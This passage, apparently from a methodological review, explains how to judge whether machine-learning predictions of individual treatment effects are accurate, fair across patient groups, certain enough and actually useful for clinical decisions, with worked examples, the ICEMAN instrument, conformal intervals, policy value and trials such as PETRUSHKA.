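**Under-representation.** A model may make errors for a group because that group is rare in the training data. The group is usually rare in the test data too, which makes those errors hard to detect. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, a study of treatment predictions in psychosis, had too few Black, Asian and other participants to assess separately, and combined them as "Non-White". If a model errs in opposite directions for Black and Asian patients, the errors can cancel out and make the model look accurate for the combined group. The study's other sample, of people in a first episode, was 95% White, which left too few participants to compare even White with Non-White patients.

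In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. It used predicted future costs as a substitute for medical need, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

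A model can be well calibrated in every group and still misguide decisions if the outcome it predicts reflects patients' health differently across groups. Suppose a support programme prevents ten medical crises per 100 patients in each of two groups, but hospitals admit 80% of crises in the first group and 50% in the second. A model that correctly predicts eight and five admissions prevented per 100 patients will pass a calibration check in both groups. But if the programme is offered only to patients in groups with a predicted benefit of at least six, the second group will miss out despite benefiting just as much. The reviewer therefore has to check whether the outcome means the same thing in each group.

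A model's inputs can also be less accurate for some patients. Pulse oximeters estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, and tend to read too high when skin is darker. Sjoding and colleagues (2020) compared readings of 92% to 96% with arterial blood tests at a US hospital. True saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of the measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients. A model that receives the same reading for a Black patient and a White patient will process them as if their blood oxygen were the same. In trials of oxygen targets, the error also changes the treatment patients receive. If a device reads 3 points too high, a patient kept at a target of 88% to 92% has a true saturation of 85% to 89%.

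### Judging a claimed difference with ICEMAN

When an audit or a trial reports that a group responds differently, the reviewer has to decide whether to believe it. Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020) designed ICEMAN for this purpose in *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses*. It has five core questions for a single trial and eight for a meta-analysis, each with four possible answers. The user then rates the claim's credibility as very low (roughly a probability below 25% that the difference is real), low (25% to 50%), moderate (51% to 75%) or high (above 75%).

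A pooled analysis of two trials, HOT-ICU and HOT-COVID, included 3,654 intensive care patients randomised to a lower or higher target for oxygen pressure in arterial blood. Mortality after 90 days was 40.4% with the lower target and 40.9% with the higher one. The investigators tested whether the target's effect on mortality and on days alive without life support varied with 14 patient characteristics. With the lower target, patients with cancer seemed to do worse on both outcomes, and patients with COVID-19 seemed to have more days alive without life support.

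| ICEMAN question for meta-analyses | What the pooled analysis offers |
|---|---|
| Does the comparison lie within trials rather than between them? | For cancer, it can. For COVID-19, it lies mostly between the trials. |
| Is the difference similar from trial to trial? | Hard to tell for COVID-19, because HOT-ICU had only 110 such patients. |
| If the comparison is between trials, are there many? | There are two. |
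| Did the investigators correctly predict the direction? | For cancer, they predicted the opposite. |
| Does a test suggest that chance is an unlikely explanation? | P = 0.03 and 0.02 for cancer, and 0.04 for COVID-19. |
| Did they test few characteristics or allow for the number? | They tested 14 and added a correction only as a later check. |
| Did they use a random-effects model? | Only baseline outcomes could vary between hospitals. The treatment effect could not. |
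| Did they avoid arbitrary cut-offs? | Cancer and COVID-19 need none. |

With 14 characteristics and two outcomes, chance alone would produce 1.4 significant results on average, and the analysis found three. All three have P-values between 0.01 and 0.05, the weakest significant band under ICEMAN's thresholds of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.005. The investigators rated the cancer findings as low in credibility and the COVID-19 finding as moderate.

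The COVID-19 rating seems too high. All 726 patients in HOT-COVID had the disease, so the comparison is largely between one trial and the other. The HOT-COVID patients were also younger, had fewer failing organs and received treatment later in the pandemic. Comparing the two trials directly for the same outcome also gave P = 0.04. "COVID-19" may therefore indicate little more than which trial a patient was in, like the blood marker in the two-laboratory example.

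Few pooled analyses would do well on ICEMAN's questions. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effect Modification Analyses in Individual Participant Data Meta-Analyses*, found 336 protocols that planned to look for effect modification. Only 12 gave an expected direction for it, and 37 explicitly planned comparisons within trials. Of 166 published reports, 32 matched their protocol in the number and choice of characteristics, and 95 had dropped at least one planned analysis.

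ICEMAN needs some adjustment before it can be applied to a model. Selby and colleagues left out its question about direction when they adapted it, because a model that combines many characteristics has no single direction to predict. In external validation, however, a finished model's predicted effect is a single effect modifier with a direction fixed in advance, so they gave these tests a lot of weight. Schandelmaier and colleagues designed ICEMAN for claims that a difference exists, so it can't be used to establish that a model is equally accurate for everyone. They acknowledge that its thresholds are arbitrary, and replications are too rare to show how often its ratings are right.

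### Remedies and what they assume

Pooling trials is the most direct way to get more patients in a small group. About 13 trials like the 1,000-patient example would narrow the interval for patients over 80 to 5 points either way. This assumes that the trials measured the same things and that the treatment works similarly in these patients across trials. The analyst also has to estimate each group's difference within each trial before combining the estimates. Pooling provides no information about people whom every trial excluded.

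Shrinkage pulls a group's noisy estimate towards the overall effect:

shrunken effect = w × (effect in the group) + (1 − w) × (overall effect), with w = σ² / (σ² + SE²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true effects across groups. Suppose the overall gain is 8 points, the observed gain in patients over 80 is zero with a standard error of 9.2, and σ is 3. Then w is about 0.1 and the shrunken estimate is 7.2 points. On average, over many groups, such estimates are closer to the truth than the raw ones. But the method assumes that this group is no more unusual than the others, and nearly all of the 7.2 comes from younger patients. It would be circular to cite that figure as evidence that the drug works in people over 80.

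Multi-accuracy methods correct the model itself. They search a separate data set for groups in which the predictions are too high or too low on average, adjust the predictions there, and repeat until no listed group has an error above a set tolerance. In terms of treatment effects, the goal is

|E[(τ(X) − τ̂(X)) · 1(X in G)]| ≤ α for every group G on the list.

Multicalibration is stricter. It requires the predictions to be right at each level of predicted effect within each group. The error within a group can exceed the tolerance α, because the formula averages over the whole population. With α at 0.5 points, the error within a group that makes up a tenth of patients can still be 5 points.

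Kern, Kim and Zhou (2024), in *Multi-Accurate CATE is Robust to Unknown Covariate Shifts*, apply the idea to T-learners by correcting the outcome model for each arm. Their method needs only the model's predictions and suitable data, so a hospital could use it on a commercial model whose workings are secret. In one application, they used a small randomised sample from the Women's Health Initiative to correct a model trained on its much larger observational study. The guarantee holds only if the correcting data are free of confounding and include treated and untreated patients of every kind, and if the list of groups to check includes the ones that matter. It covers only average error, so individual predictions may still be poor. With 50 patients per arm, a correction may reflect chance more than the model's error.

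The diabetes researchers used a simpler correction, a separate constant for each drug in each ethnic group. This correction assumes that the other inputs work the same way in every group, which their data broadly supported. It also makes ethnicity an input to treatment decisions. *Role and Use of Race in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models* advises developers to investigate why racial groups differ before building those differences into a model, since race may stand in for living conditions or access to care.

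The remaining option is to use the model only in groups where it has passed the accuracy check, but the alternative may not be safer. If a hospital switches the model off for patients over 80, their doctors still have to decide on treatment, perhaps from the trial's average effect or from a risk score that nobody has checked in that age group either. A hospital that restricts the model should therefore state what doctors will use instead and what evidence would lift the restriction. Otherwise, groups that trials neglected will keep receiving care that nobody has tested in them.

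## Judging how uncertain the prediction is for one patient

A model's predictions may be accurate on average for a group of patients but too uncertain for an individual patient to guide treatment. Suppose a model predicts that a drug will lower a patient's risk of death by 7 percentage points. A trial with different participants would have produced a different figure, and so might another algorithm that performs equally well on the same data. Even if 7 points is the correct average, patients with identical records can respond differently. Each of these uncertainties needs its own check. For example, a larger trial reduces sampling error but not the variation among patients with identical records.

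### Intervals for the predicted effect

A confidence interval for a predicted effect describes sampling error in the estimated CATE. For a causal forest, the software estimates a standard error from how much predictions vary between groups of trees grown on different subsamples. The code in *Leveraging machine learning to estimate individualized treatment effects in cluster-randomized trials* then calculates

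95% interval = predicted effect ± 1.96 × standard error.

With a prediction of 7 points and a standard error of 3, the interval runs from about 1 to 13. A bootstrap interval takes more computing. The analyst draws a new sample of the same size from the trial's patients, at random and with replacement, then repeats the whole modelling procedure on it. After several hundred repetitions, the middle 95% of the patient's predictions form the interval. If the analyst chooses the variables once and repeats only the final fit, the interval will be too narrow.

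Either interval is meant to contain the patient's CATE in 95% of repeated trials, but it can do so less often for unusual patients. A forest estimates a patient's effect from similar patients, so it pulls extreme effects towards the average. If the patient's true CATE is 15 points but similar patients average 9, a standard error of 2 gives an interval from 5 to 13, which does not contain 15.

Intervals can have good coverage on average and still fail for some patients. In one simulated setting with 1,600 patients, *Causal machine learning for heterogeneous treatment effects* (2024) found that 95% intervals from a half-sample bootstrap contained the true CATE 93.2% of the time on average, but only 3.2% of the time for the worst-covered individual. Using too few trees can also make intervals too narrow. *causalfe* (2026), which adapts causal forests to repeated measurements, reports coverage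 below 95% and warns that its method tends to underestimate uncertainty when the number of trees is moderate. Nobody knows a real patient's CATE, so analysts can check coverage only by simulation. They can keep the trial's real patient characteristics, generate outcomes with known effects, and report coverage for different kinds of patient as well as the average.

These intervals also leave out errors that don't come from sampling. *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* separates statistical uncertainty from causal uncertainty. Causal uncertainty comes from assumptions, such as the absence of unrecorded confounders, and doesn't shrink as the sample grows. If unrecorded frailty could bias the estimate by up to 3 points either way, the interval from 1 to 13 widens to −2 to 16.

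An interval for a patient in a new hospital must also allow for differences between settings. *Precision Mental Health* (2025) simulated such intervals for depression treatment. Coverage was about 95% or more for most patient profiles, but close to 100% in some scenarios, which suggests that the intervals were wider than necessary.

### When equally good models disagree

Bouvier, Peyrot and colleagues (2023), in *Do machine learning methods lead to similar individualized treatment rules?*, applied 22 methods to the International Stroke Trial. They trained the models on two thirds of the hospitals and compared the models' advice for patients in the rest. The share of patients advised to take aspirin ranged from 11% to 90%, depending on the method. Two methods near those extremes must have given different advice for at least 78% of the patients. Yet the estimated share of patients alive and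 independent at six months was 40.0% under one method's advice and 39.9% under the other's, compared with 39.6% if everyone took aspirin.

They also measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two unrelated methods each recommend aspirin for 55% of patients, they will agree on 50.5% of patients by chance, and kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, will be zero. Regression-based meta-learners agreed well with one another, with kappas from 0.77 to 1, but most methods from different families agreed little. In CRASH-3, a trial of tranexamic acid for head injury, one method recommended the drug for everyone and another recommended it for nobody.

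To check whether a model's advice is stable, an analyst can:

1. Fix the decision threshold and choose a set of test patients.
2. Refit the model on, say, 100 bootstrap samples, keeping the algorithm the same.
3. Refit it on the original data with 100 random seeds, then with several other algorithms.
4. Keep only the versions that perform about as well as the original on held-out patients.
5. For each test patient, report the range of predictions and the share of refits that change the advice, separately for samples, seeds and algorithms.

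Suppose refits vary around the original prediction with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the threshold is 5. A patient with a predicted gain of 7 will get different advice in about 25% of refits, and one with a predicted gain of 12 in about 1%. The range of predictions matters as well as how often the advice changes. A change in advice does little harm if the predictions range only from 4.8 to 5.2 points, but a range from −10 to 20 means that the data provide little information about how much the patient would gain.

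*Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) sets out a similar procedure for models that predict outcomes. It separates instability caused by changes in the training data from instability caused by randomness in the fitting. A modest number of refits can be enough if they are varied enough. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), a small set of models closely reproduced the disagreement among roughly 2 million models. Both studies concern predicted outcomes, and predicted treatment effects are probably less stable.

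*Representation Multiplicity in Causal Forests* (2026) shows that repeating information in extra columns can alter a causal forest's predicted effects and treatment rules. The forest considers a random selection of columns at each split, so weight is more likely to be considered if a trial records it in both kilograms and pounds. The paper's proposed remedy is to treat equivalent columns as one when drawing the selection.

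Averaging predictions over many runs can remove most of their dependence on the random seed. *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation* (2026) traces this dependence to randomness in the algorithm and to how the analyst splits the data, and proves that averaging over enough subsamples makes any algorithm's predictions stable. But a stable prediction can still be wrong, because every run uses the same trial.

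### How many patients the treatment could harm

Now suppose the model is exactly right. Among patients with a given set of characteristics, 30% die without the drug and 20% die with it, so the CATE is 10 points. Each of these mixes of patients saved and killed would produce those death rates:

| If the drug | Saved by the drug | Killed by the drug | Die either way | Survive either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
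| Kills nobody | 10% | 0% | 20% | 70% |
| Has outcomes unrelated to those without it | 24% | 14% | 6% | 56% |
| Kills as many as possible | 30% | 20% | 0% | 50% |

In general, if r₀ is the risk of death without treatment and r₁ the risk with it,

max(0, r₁ − r₀) ≤ share killed ≤ min(r₁, 1 − r₀),

and the share saved is the share killed plus the CATE. Here the drug kills between 0% and 20% of patients and saves between 10% and 30%. The upper limit for deaths caused by the drug is 20% because only 20% of treated patients die. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that these limits are the tightest possible, even with unlimited data. The data settle the share harmed only if, for every kind of patient, the outcome is certain under at least one of the treatments. An ordinary parallel trial, which gives each patient one treatment or the other, therefore can't narrow the range without further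 assumptions or new patient characteristics.

Measuring a new characteristic can greatly lower the upper limit on the share of patients the drug kills. Suppose a blood marker picks out a quarter of these patients, whose risk of death falls from 90% to 50% with the drug, while the others have a 10% risk with or without it. The drug can kill at most 10% of each group, because only 10% of the marked patients would survive without it and only 10% of the others die with it. The upper limit for all the patients together falls from 20% to 10%.

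An assumption can also narrow the range, but the trial can't test whether it holds. For example, if patients who would survive without the drug are no more likely than average to die with it, the drug kills at most 14% of patients. *Bounding Causal Effects for Ordinal Outcomes Under Positive Dependence* (2026) makes this kind of assumption for a 500-patient trial of clot removal after stroke, where the bounds were only weakly informative without it.

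### Conformal intervals for a patient's own effect

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to build an interval for a new person's result. Lei and Candès (2020), in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, adapted it to the difference between a patient's two potential outcomes. In a randomised trial, the simplest version works as follows:

1. Divide the trial's patients into a training part and a calibration part.
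2. Use the training part to build an outcome model for each arm.
3. In the calibration part, find the size of error that covers 95% of patients in each arm, with a small correction for the number of patients.
4. For a new patient, add and subtract that error from the predicted outcome with treatment and from the predicted outcome without it.
5. Take the smallest and largest differences between the two ranges.

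The resulting interval contains the new patient's effect with at least 90% probability, because each range can miss 5% of the time. This holds even if the outcome models are poor, as long as new patients resemble those in the trial. In observational data, the analyst must also correct for differences between treated and untreated patients. *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025) notes that unrecorded confounding often undermines this correction.

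The coverage guarantee holds on average across patients, so, as with calibration, coverage can be good overall but poor in a small group. Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage for every kind of patient and still give useful intervals.

The intervals are often too wide to support a decision. Suppose a drug lowers systolic blood pressure by 8 mm Hg on average, and outcomes in each arm vary around their predictions with a standard deviation of 12. The range for each predicted outcome extends 23.5 mm Hg either way, so the interval for the effect runs from a rise of 39 to a fall of 55. A larger trial would barely narrow it. Intervals for death are even less helpful. In the group where 30% die untreated and 20% die treated, an interval guaranteed to cover 90% of patients has to include the possibilities that treatment kills the patient, saves the patient or makes no difference.

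In *Localized conformal inference for individual treatment effects*, Delbianco and Tohmé (2026) compared several methods on simulated data sets of 4,000 people, aiming for 90% coverage. The average effect was about 2 units.

| Method | Intervals containing the person's own effect | Same, in the worst-covered tenth | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal-forest interval for the CATE | 22% | 13% | 2.0 |
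| Lei and Candès's method for new patients | 87% | 58% | 11.3 |
| Conformal meta-learner | 95% | 62% | 15.7 |
| Delbianco and Tohmé's localised method | 99% | 98% | 18.2 |

The forest's interval is for a group average, so its 22% is not a fault, but it shows how misleading it would be to present that interval to a patient as the range of what might happen to them. The localised method gives more weight to calibration patients who resemble the new one, which improves coverage for people whom the other methods cover badly. But an interval 18 units long excludes zero only if the predicted effect is larger than about 9. In another 4.7% of cases the interval was infinite, because the calibration data had too few similar patients in one arm.

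### Whether such predictions are individual at all

In *Statistical pitfalls of personalized medicine*, Senn (2018) argues that researchers often mistake chance for a lasting difference between patients. He describes a trial in which 71 patients each took the same drug at two different doses. Twenty responded to both doses, 29 to neither, 14 only to the higher dose and eight only to the lower. A drug that works at a low dose should also work at a higher one, so those eight results probably reflect variation from one occasion to the next. If so, perhaps eight of the 14 who responded only to the higher dose also did so by chance.

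An ordinary trial can't show whether some patients respond to a drug and others don't, or whether each patient's response varies from one occasion to the next. In Senn's headache example, 60% of people are free of pain two hours after taking paracetamol, compared with 50% after a placebo. The result would be the same if the drug worked for everyone on 60% of occasions or for 60% of people on every occasion. In the first case, there is no group of responders to find. Senn recommends N-of-1 trials, which give one patient each treatment several times. They suit recurring conditions such as migraine, but can't be used when the outcome is death.

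*Does evidence support the high expectations placed in precision medicine?* offers some support for Senn's view. In most of the trials it reviewed, outcomes varied about as much with the treatment as without it, or less. If some patients gained a lot and others nothing, we might expect outcomes to vary more with treatment. This evidence is indirect, though, because a drug that helps the sickest patients most can leave the variation unchanged or reduce it.

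Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, argue that a doctor can choose a treatment without knowing the patient's own effect. In their example, 49% of patients recover with treatment and 21% without it. Treatment benefits between 28% and 49% of them and harms between 0% and 21%. Whatever the exact figures, treating them all produces the most recoveries, so the doctor needs only the average effect for such patients (the CATE). Senn's two positions are compatible because a model may provide useful averages for narrower groups even if it can't identify individual responders.

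Dawid and Senn were answering Judea Pearl and Scott Mueller, who want decisions to take account of the probabilities of benefit and harm. Their approach appeals because many people see killing a patient as worse than failing to save one. Kallus likewise argues that a treatment with no average effect can't be called harmless if it might hurt many people.

But giving extra weight to harm makes the decision depend on something a trial can't measure. Suppose a doctor counts a death caused by the drug as twice as bad as a death it fails to prevent. In the example with death rates of 30% and 20%, the drug is worth giving if it saves 10% of patients and kills nobody, but not if it saves 24% and kills 14%. *Starting Small* (2024) describes a cautious rule that treats only if the average gain exceeds half the largest share of patients the drug could be harming. If 30% died without the drug and 21%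 with it, the gain of 9 points would be less than the required 10.5, so the rule would withhold the drug and nine more patients in every hundred would die. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) also concludes that, when the outcome is death, basing decisions on unobservable harm usually leads to more deaths.

The case for using the CATE to choose a treatment today is therefore stronger. The bounds are more useful for deciding whether to look for better markers. In the 30% and 20% example, even a perfect marker couldn't reduce deaths below 20% if the drug kills nobody, but it could prevent every death if the drug kills 20% of patients.

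### Turning an interval into advice

The interval to compare with the decision threshold is the one for the CATE, widened where necessary for possible confounding or a new setting. If all of it lies above the threshold, the advice is to treat. If all of it lies below, the advice is not to treat. Otherwise the model gives no advice. With a threshold of 5 points:

| Predicted gain | 95% interval | Advice |
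|---|---|---|
| 12 points | 6 to 18 | Treat |
| 7 points | 1 to 13 | No advice |
| 1 point | −2 to 4 | Do not treat |

*From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* uses zero as the dividing line, which would turn the second row into advice to treat. Zero is appropriate only if any benefit, however small, would justify treatment. The model should also give no advice if changing the random seed or using an equally good algorithm often moves the patient's prediction across the threshold.

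The confidence level determines how many patients get advice. In *Predicting Individual Treatment Effects*, Jaki, Chang and colleagues (2024) analysed pooled trials of 2,910 people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease. Their 80% intervals excluded zero for about 40% of patients, which they present as a sign of the method's potential. But if the treatments had affected nobody, accurate 80% intervals would still have excluded zero for about 20%. The usual 95% intervals would be about one and a half times as wide, so fewer patients would get clear advice.

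When the model gives no advice, the doctor must still decide whether to treat, so the default matters. The rule in *Treatment Policy Design in the Presence of Measurement Error* (2026) withholds treatment unless the lower limit of the estimated benefit is above zero. That is sensible for an unproven or dangerous drug, but it would be a poor default for a drug that reduced deaths by an average of 8 percentage points in a trial. If 600 patients with that average benefit received no advice and went untreated, about 48 more would die than if all of them had been treated.

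*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) instead scores declining to advise as the average outcome of the two treatments plus a small bonus. The bonus sets how small the treatment effect must be for abstaining to score higher than choosing the better treatment. Because the better treatment beats the average by half the difference between the two, a bonus of 1 point favors abstaining whenever the true effect is between −2 and 2 points. The true effect is unknown, so the learned rule may still abstain for the wrong patients.

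If the best estimate of a patient's gain is 7 points and the threshold is 5, the patient should get the drug, however wide the interval. Someone who follows Dawid and Senn's reasoning might therefore object to abstaining at all. But a raw prediction often isn't the best estimate. Suppose the model predicts a gain of 2 points with a standard error of 3, the trial's average gain is 8, and true effects vary between patients with a standard deviation of 2. The shrinkage formula used earlier for small groups gives the prediction a weight of 4/(4 + 9), or 0.31, and the combined estimate is about 6.2 points. This is above the threshold, so the drug is probably worth taking, but a doctor who relied on the raw prediction would have withheld it.

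## Deciding whether the model should guide treatment

Good advice for individual patients should improve outcomes across the whole group, but whether it does depends on what doctors would do without the model. If they already give an effective drug to everyone, the model can improve outcomes only by identifying patients who would do better without the drug.

### Estimating policy value from a randomised trial

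Researchers can use a randomized trial to estimate a model's policy value, the average outcome if doctors followed its recommendations, even if no doctor in the trial saw them. This is possible because many patients were randomly assigned the treatment the model would have recommended. Efthimiou and colleagues compare these patients with those assigned a different treatment.

In the earlier invented trial of 3,000 patients, the model predicted gains of 1, 4 and 9 points, and the observed gains were 3, 4 and 5. With a decision threshold of 2 points, following the model's predictions would mean not giving the drug to the low group.

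| Group | Model's advice | Deaths, treated as advised | Deaths, treated the opposite way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No drug | 100 of 500 | 85 of 500 |
| Middle | Drug | 80 of 500 | 100 of 500 |
| High | Drug | 75 of 500 | 100 of 500 |
| All | | 255 of 1,500 (17%) | 285 of 1,500 (19%) |

The policy value is a death rate of 17%. This simple average is correct because every patient had an even chance of receiving either treatment. If the trial had given the drug to two thirds of its patients, too few of the matching patients would come from the low group, and the same calculation would give 16.4%. Weighting corrects this:

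policy value = (1/n) Σ 1(tᵢ = advice for patient i) · Yᵢ / eᵢ,

where eᵢ is the probability that the trial assigned patient i the advised treatment.

### Choosing the comparison

The same trial can estimate the death rate under any other rule that uses recorded characteristics. Suppose 300 of the patients have kidney disease, 150 in each arm, and 30 of the 150 die in each arm. A doctor might then follow the simple rule of giving the drug to everyone without kidney disease.

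| Policy | Patients treated | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0% | 20% |
| Do the opposite of the model's advice | 33% | 19% |
| Assign treatment at random, as in the trial | 50% | 18% |
| Follow the model | 67% | 17% |
| Treat everyone | 100% | 16% |
| Treat everyone without kidney disease | 90% | 16% |

The model beats random assignment by 1 percentage point, but following it would cause 30 more deaths among 3,000 patients than treating everyone. Random assignment is a weak comparison because it withholds an effective drug from half the patients. Treating two thirds of the patients, chosen by lottery, would give a death rate of 17.3%, so most of the model's advantage over random assignment comes from treating more people. Doing the opposite of what a model advises is an even weaker comparison. The oxygen-target model's reported gain of 6.4 points came from that comparison, and it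 shrank to 2.0 points when the model was compared with using a higher target for everyone.

Efthimiou and colleagues show that competing models rank in the same order whether the analyst compares them with following the opposite advice, treating nobody, or treating everyone. The choice of comparison therefore doesn't change which model looks best, but it can affect whether any of them seems worth using.

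The model and the policy of treating everyone differ only in the low group, so

extra deaths under the model = share left untreated × benefit they would have had,

which is one third of 3 points. The 95% confidence interval for this 1-point difference runs from about −0.6 to 2.6 points. The trial can't prove that the model is worse than treating everyone, but it provides no reason to switch to the model.

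Routine care may be harder for a model to outperform than any fixed rule. *Personalization of Treatment for Patients with Childhood-Abuse-Related Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* recommends comparing algorithms with routine care because therapists might already match patients to the right therapy by intuition. An ordinary trial can't test this because it assigns treatments at random instead of letting doctors choose. Investigators can still learn which treatment doctors would have chosen by asking them to record it before randomisation.

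### Net benefit at a decision threshold

The death rates above ignore the side effects, burden and cost of treatment. Net benefit, a measure that Andrew Vickers and colleagues adapted to treatment decisions, subtracts them:

net benefit = (death rate if nobody is treated − death rate under the policy) − threshold × share treated.

With a threshold of 2 percentage points, treating 100 patients has to prevent at least two deaths to be worthwhile. The table gives the net benefit of each policy in percentage points. Following the model means giving the drug only to patients whose predicted gain reaches the threshold, so changing the threshold can change which patients are treated.

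| Policy | Threshold 2 | Threshold 3.5 | Threshold 4.5 | Threshold 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat everyone | 2.00 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −2.00 |
| Treat everyone without kidney disease | 2.20 | 0.85 | −0.05 | −1.40 |
| Follow the model | 1.67 | 0.67 | 0.17 | −0.33 |

The model is the best choice only if the threshold is between about 4.1 and 5 points. Below that range, the kidney rule does better. Above it, the model's predicted gain of 9 points still favors treating the high group, but their true gain of 5 is too small to justify treatment. A model that ranks patients correctly can therefore do harm if its predictions are too extreme.

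Analysts often plot net benefit over a range of thresholds as a decision curve. Patients and doctors should choose the range before anyone sees the results, since a wide enough range will often include some threshold at which the model has the highest net benefit. Net benefit also treats the burden of treatment as the same for every patient. If the drug causes serious bleeding mainly in older people, the analyst should measure bleeding separately in older and younger patients instead of accounting for it with a single threshold.

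### When effect modification is not actionable

Treatment effects can vary between patients even when doctors have no reason to treat those patients differently. Tests such as the one in *A Machine-Learning-Compatible Omnibus Test for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* check only whether the average effect varies with a chosen set of patient characteristics.

Ashouri and Henderson (2025), in *Evaluating and Testing for Actionable Treatment Effect Heterogeneity*, go a step further and measure whether modelling the variation improves predictions for new patients:

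1. Fit the chosen model, letting the treatment effect vary.
2. Build a twin that gives everyone the same effect. To do this, subtract a constant effect from the outcome of each treated patient, then train the same algorithm on the adjusted outcomes without telling it who received treatment. Choose the constant that gives the smallest squared error.
3. Use nested cross-validation to estimate how much the two models' squared errors differ in new patients, with a confidence interval.

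The analyst can calculate an "h-value" from the interval, which measures how confident they can be that the gain in prediction is large enough to matter.

The comparison is fair because the two models differ only in whether the treatment effect can vary. But it measures how well they predict outcomes, and differences in treatment effect barely influence those predictions. In a trial with equal arms, the largest possible reduction in squared error is a quarter of the variance of the treatment effects. For true benefits of 3, 4 and 5 percentage points, that is roughly 1/9,000 of the variance in who dies. The comparison also doesn't account for the decision threshold, so even a clear improvement in prediction may not change anyone's treatment. Policy value and net benefit are closer to what "actionable" should mean.

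In *A Causal Machine Learning Framework for Treatment Personalization in Clinical Trials*, Minoccheri, Tesic and colleagues (2026) used policy value to test whether endoscopy helps doctors choose maintenance treatment for ulcerative colitis, an inflammatory bowel disease. The UNIFI trial had randomised 561 patients to placebo or to the drug ustekinumab every eight or 12 weeks. Endoscopic findings were significantly associated with the drug's predicted effect (P < 0.001). But the policy that used endoscopy had an estimated remission rate of 33.0%, compared with 30.5% for one that used only routine clinical data, and the interval for the difference ran from −1.6 to 6.6 percentage points.

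Minoccheri and colleagues conclude that the endoscopic scores reflect disease severity and are not stable effect modifiers. Adding the scores improved predictions of remission in the placebo group but made them slightly worse in patients treated every eight weeks. The small P-value doesn't contradict this conclusion, because it shows that the model's predictions vary with endoscopic findings, not that true effects do. The researchers say routine measures such as calprotectin, a marker of gut inflammation, capture the variation that matters for decisions, but the evidence for that is also weak. The drug raised the remission rate by 14.6 percentage points in patients with a high calprotectin level and by 5.4 points in the rest, and a rough interval for the difference runs from −11 to 30 points.

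Their study also shows how badly a policy value can mislead when it comes from training patients. For policies that chose among all three arms, the estimated remission rates were 58.8% with endoscopy and 60.5% without it. In held-out patients they fell to 30.5% and 36.8%. The researchers used a doubly robust estimator,

V = (1/n) Σ [ μₐ(xᵢ) + 1(tᵢ = a)·(Yᵢ − μₐ(xᵢ)) / eₐ ],

where a is the treatment advised for patient i, μₐ(xᵢ) is the predicted chance of remission with it, and eₐ is the probability that the trial assigned it. The second term corrects the prediction with the outcomes of matching patients. An overfitted model has already absorbed those outcomes, so the correction nearly vanishes and what remains is the model's own forecast for whichever treatment it favours.

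The published comparison is between policies with and without endoscopy. Before adopting either, a clinic would need to know how each compares with giving everyone the drug every eight weeks. In every subgroup that Minoccheri and colleagues report, remission was more common with the drug than with placebo, which gives little reason to withdraw it from anyone.

### How large a trial of model-guided care must be

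Policy value assumes that doctors follow the advice and that nothing else about care changes. A prospective trial can test both assumptions by randomising patients to model-guided or usual care. Most patients will receive the same treatment either way, which makes such trials inefficient. If advice changes treatment for 20% of patients and lowers their risk of death by 5 points, the overall difference is only 1 point. For 80% power,

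n per arm ≈ 2 × 2.8² × p(1 − p) / D²,

which gives about 33,000 patients per arm when the risk p is 30% and the difference D is 0.01.

The alternative is to randomise only patients whose care would change. The doctor records a plan before seeing the model's recommendation, and investigators randomise the patient if the two disagree. The difference among these patients is the full 5 points, so about 1,300 per arm are enough. Investigators would have to screen about 13,000 patients to find them, a fifth as many as the larger trial would randomise.

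This design also has drawbacks. Recording a plan may make doctors think harder than usual. The trial also doesn't measure the model's effects on patients whose treatment stays the same, such as the consultation time it takes up. The comparison is weaker if doctors ignore the advice. If they follow it for only 65% of the patients assigned to it, the difference falls from 5 points to 3.25, and the trial needs about 3,100 patients per arm.

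### What completed trials have found

Mental health, where patients often try several treatments before one helps, has the most completed trials. The most recent is PETRUSHKA, which tested a web-based tool for choosing an antidepressant. *A Decision-Support System to Personalize Antidepressant Treatment in Major Depressive Disorder* (Cipriani, Fernandes and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results. The trial randomised 540 adults in Brazil, Canada and the UK to the tool or to usual care. According to the trial's ISRCTN registry entry, the tool shows the patient and doctor the three most suitable drugs in ranked order, and they choose together.

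After eight weeks, 17% of patients in the tool group had stopped their antidepressant, compared with 27% in usual care (relative risk 0.62, 95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.88). At 24 weeks, the tool group's depression scores were also 1.9 points lower on a 27-point scale, but that comparison includes only 258 of the 540 patients. Cipriani and colleagues warn that the missing data and the lack of double blinding limit the findings.

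This is good evidence for using the tool as a whole, at least to keep patients on treatment for eight weeks, but much weaker evidence that the tool predicts treatment effects. The tool combines clinical data with the patient's preferences, particularly about side effects (University of Oxford, 2026). Patients may persist with a drug because they helped to choose it, even if the predictions add nothing. A trial could separate these explanations by adding a third arm, in which patients have the same conversation but the drugs are ranked by their average effects.

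*Stratified Care vs Stepped Care for Depression* (Delgadillo, Ali and colleagues, 2021) randomised 30 clinicians in northern England to either stepped or stratified care. The clinicians assessed 951 patients. In stepped care, most patients start with brief support such as guided self-help and move to longer psychotherapy if they need it. In stratified care, an algorithm sent patients with a poor predicted outcome straight to longer therapy. Depression improved substantially in 52.3% of the stratified group and 45.1% of the stepped group (odds ratio 1.40, 1.04 to 1.87).

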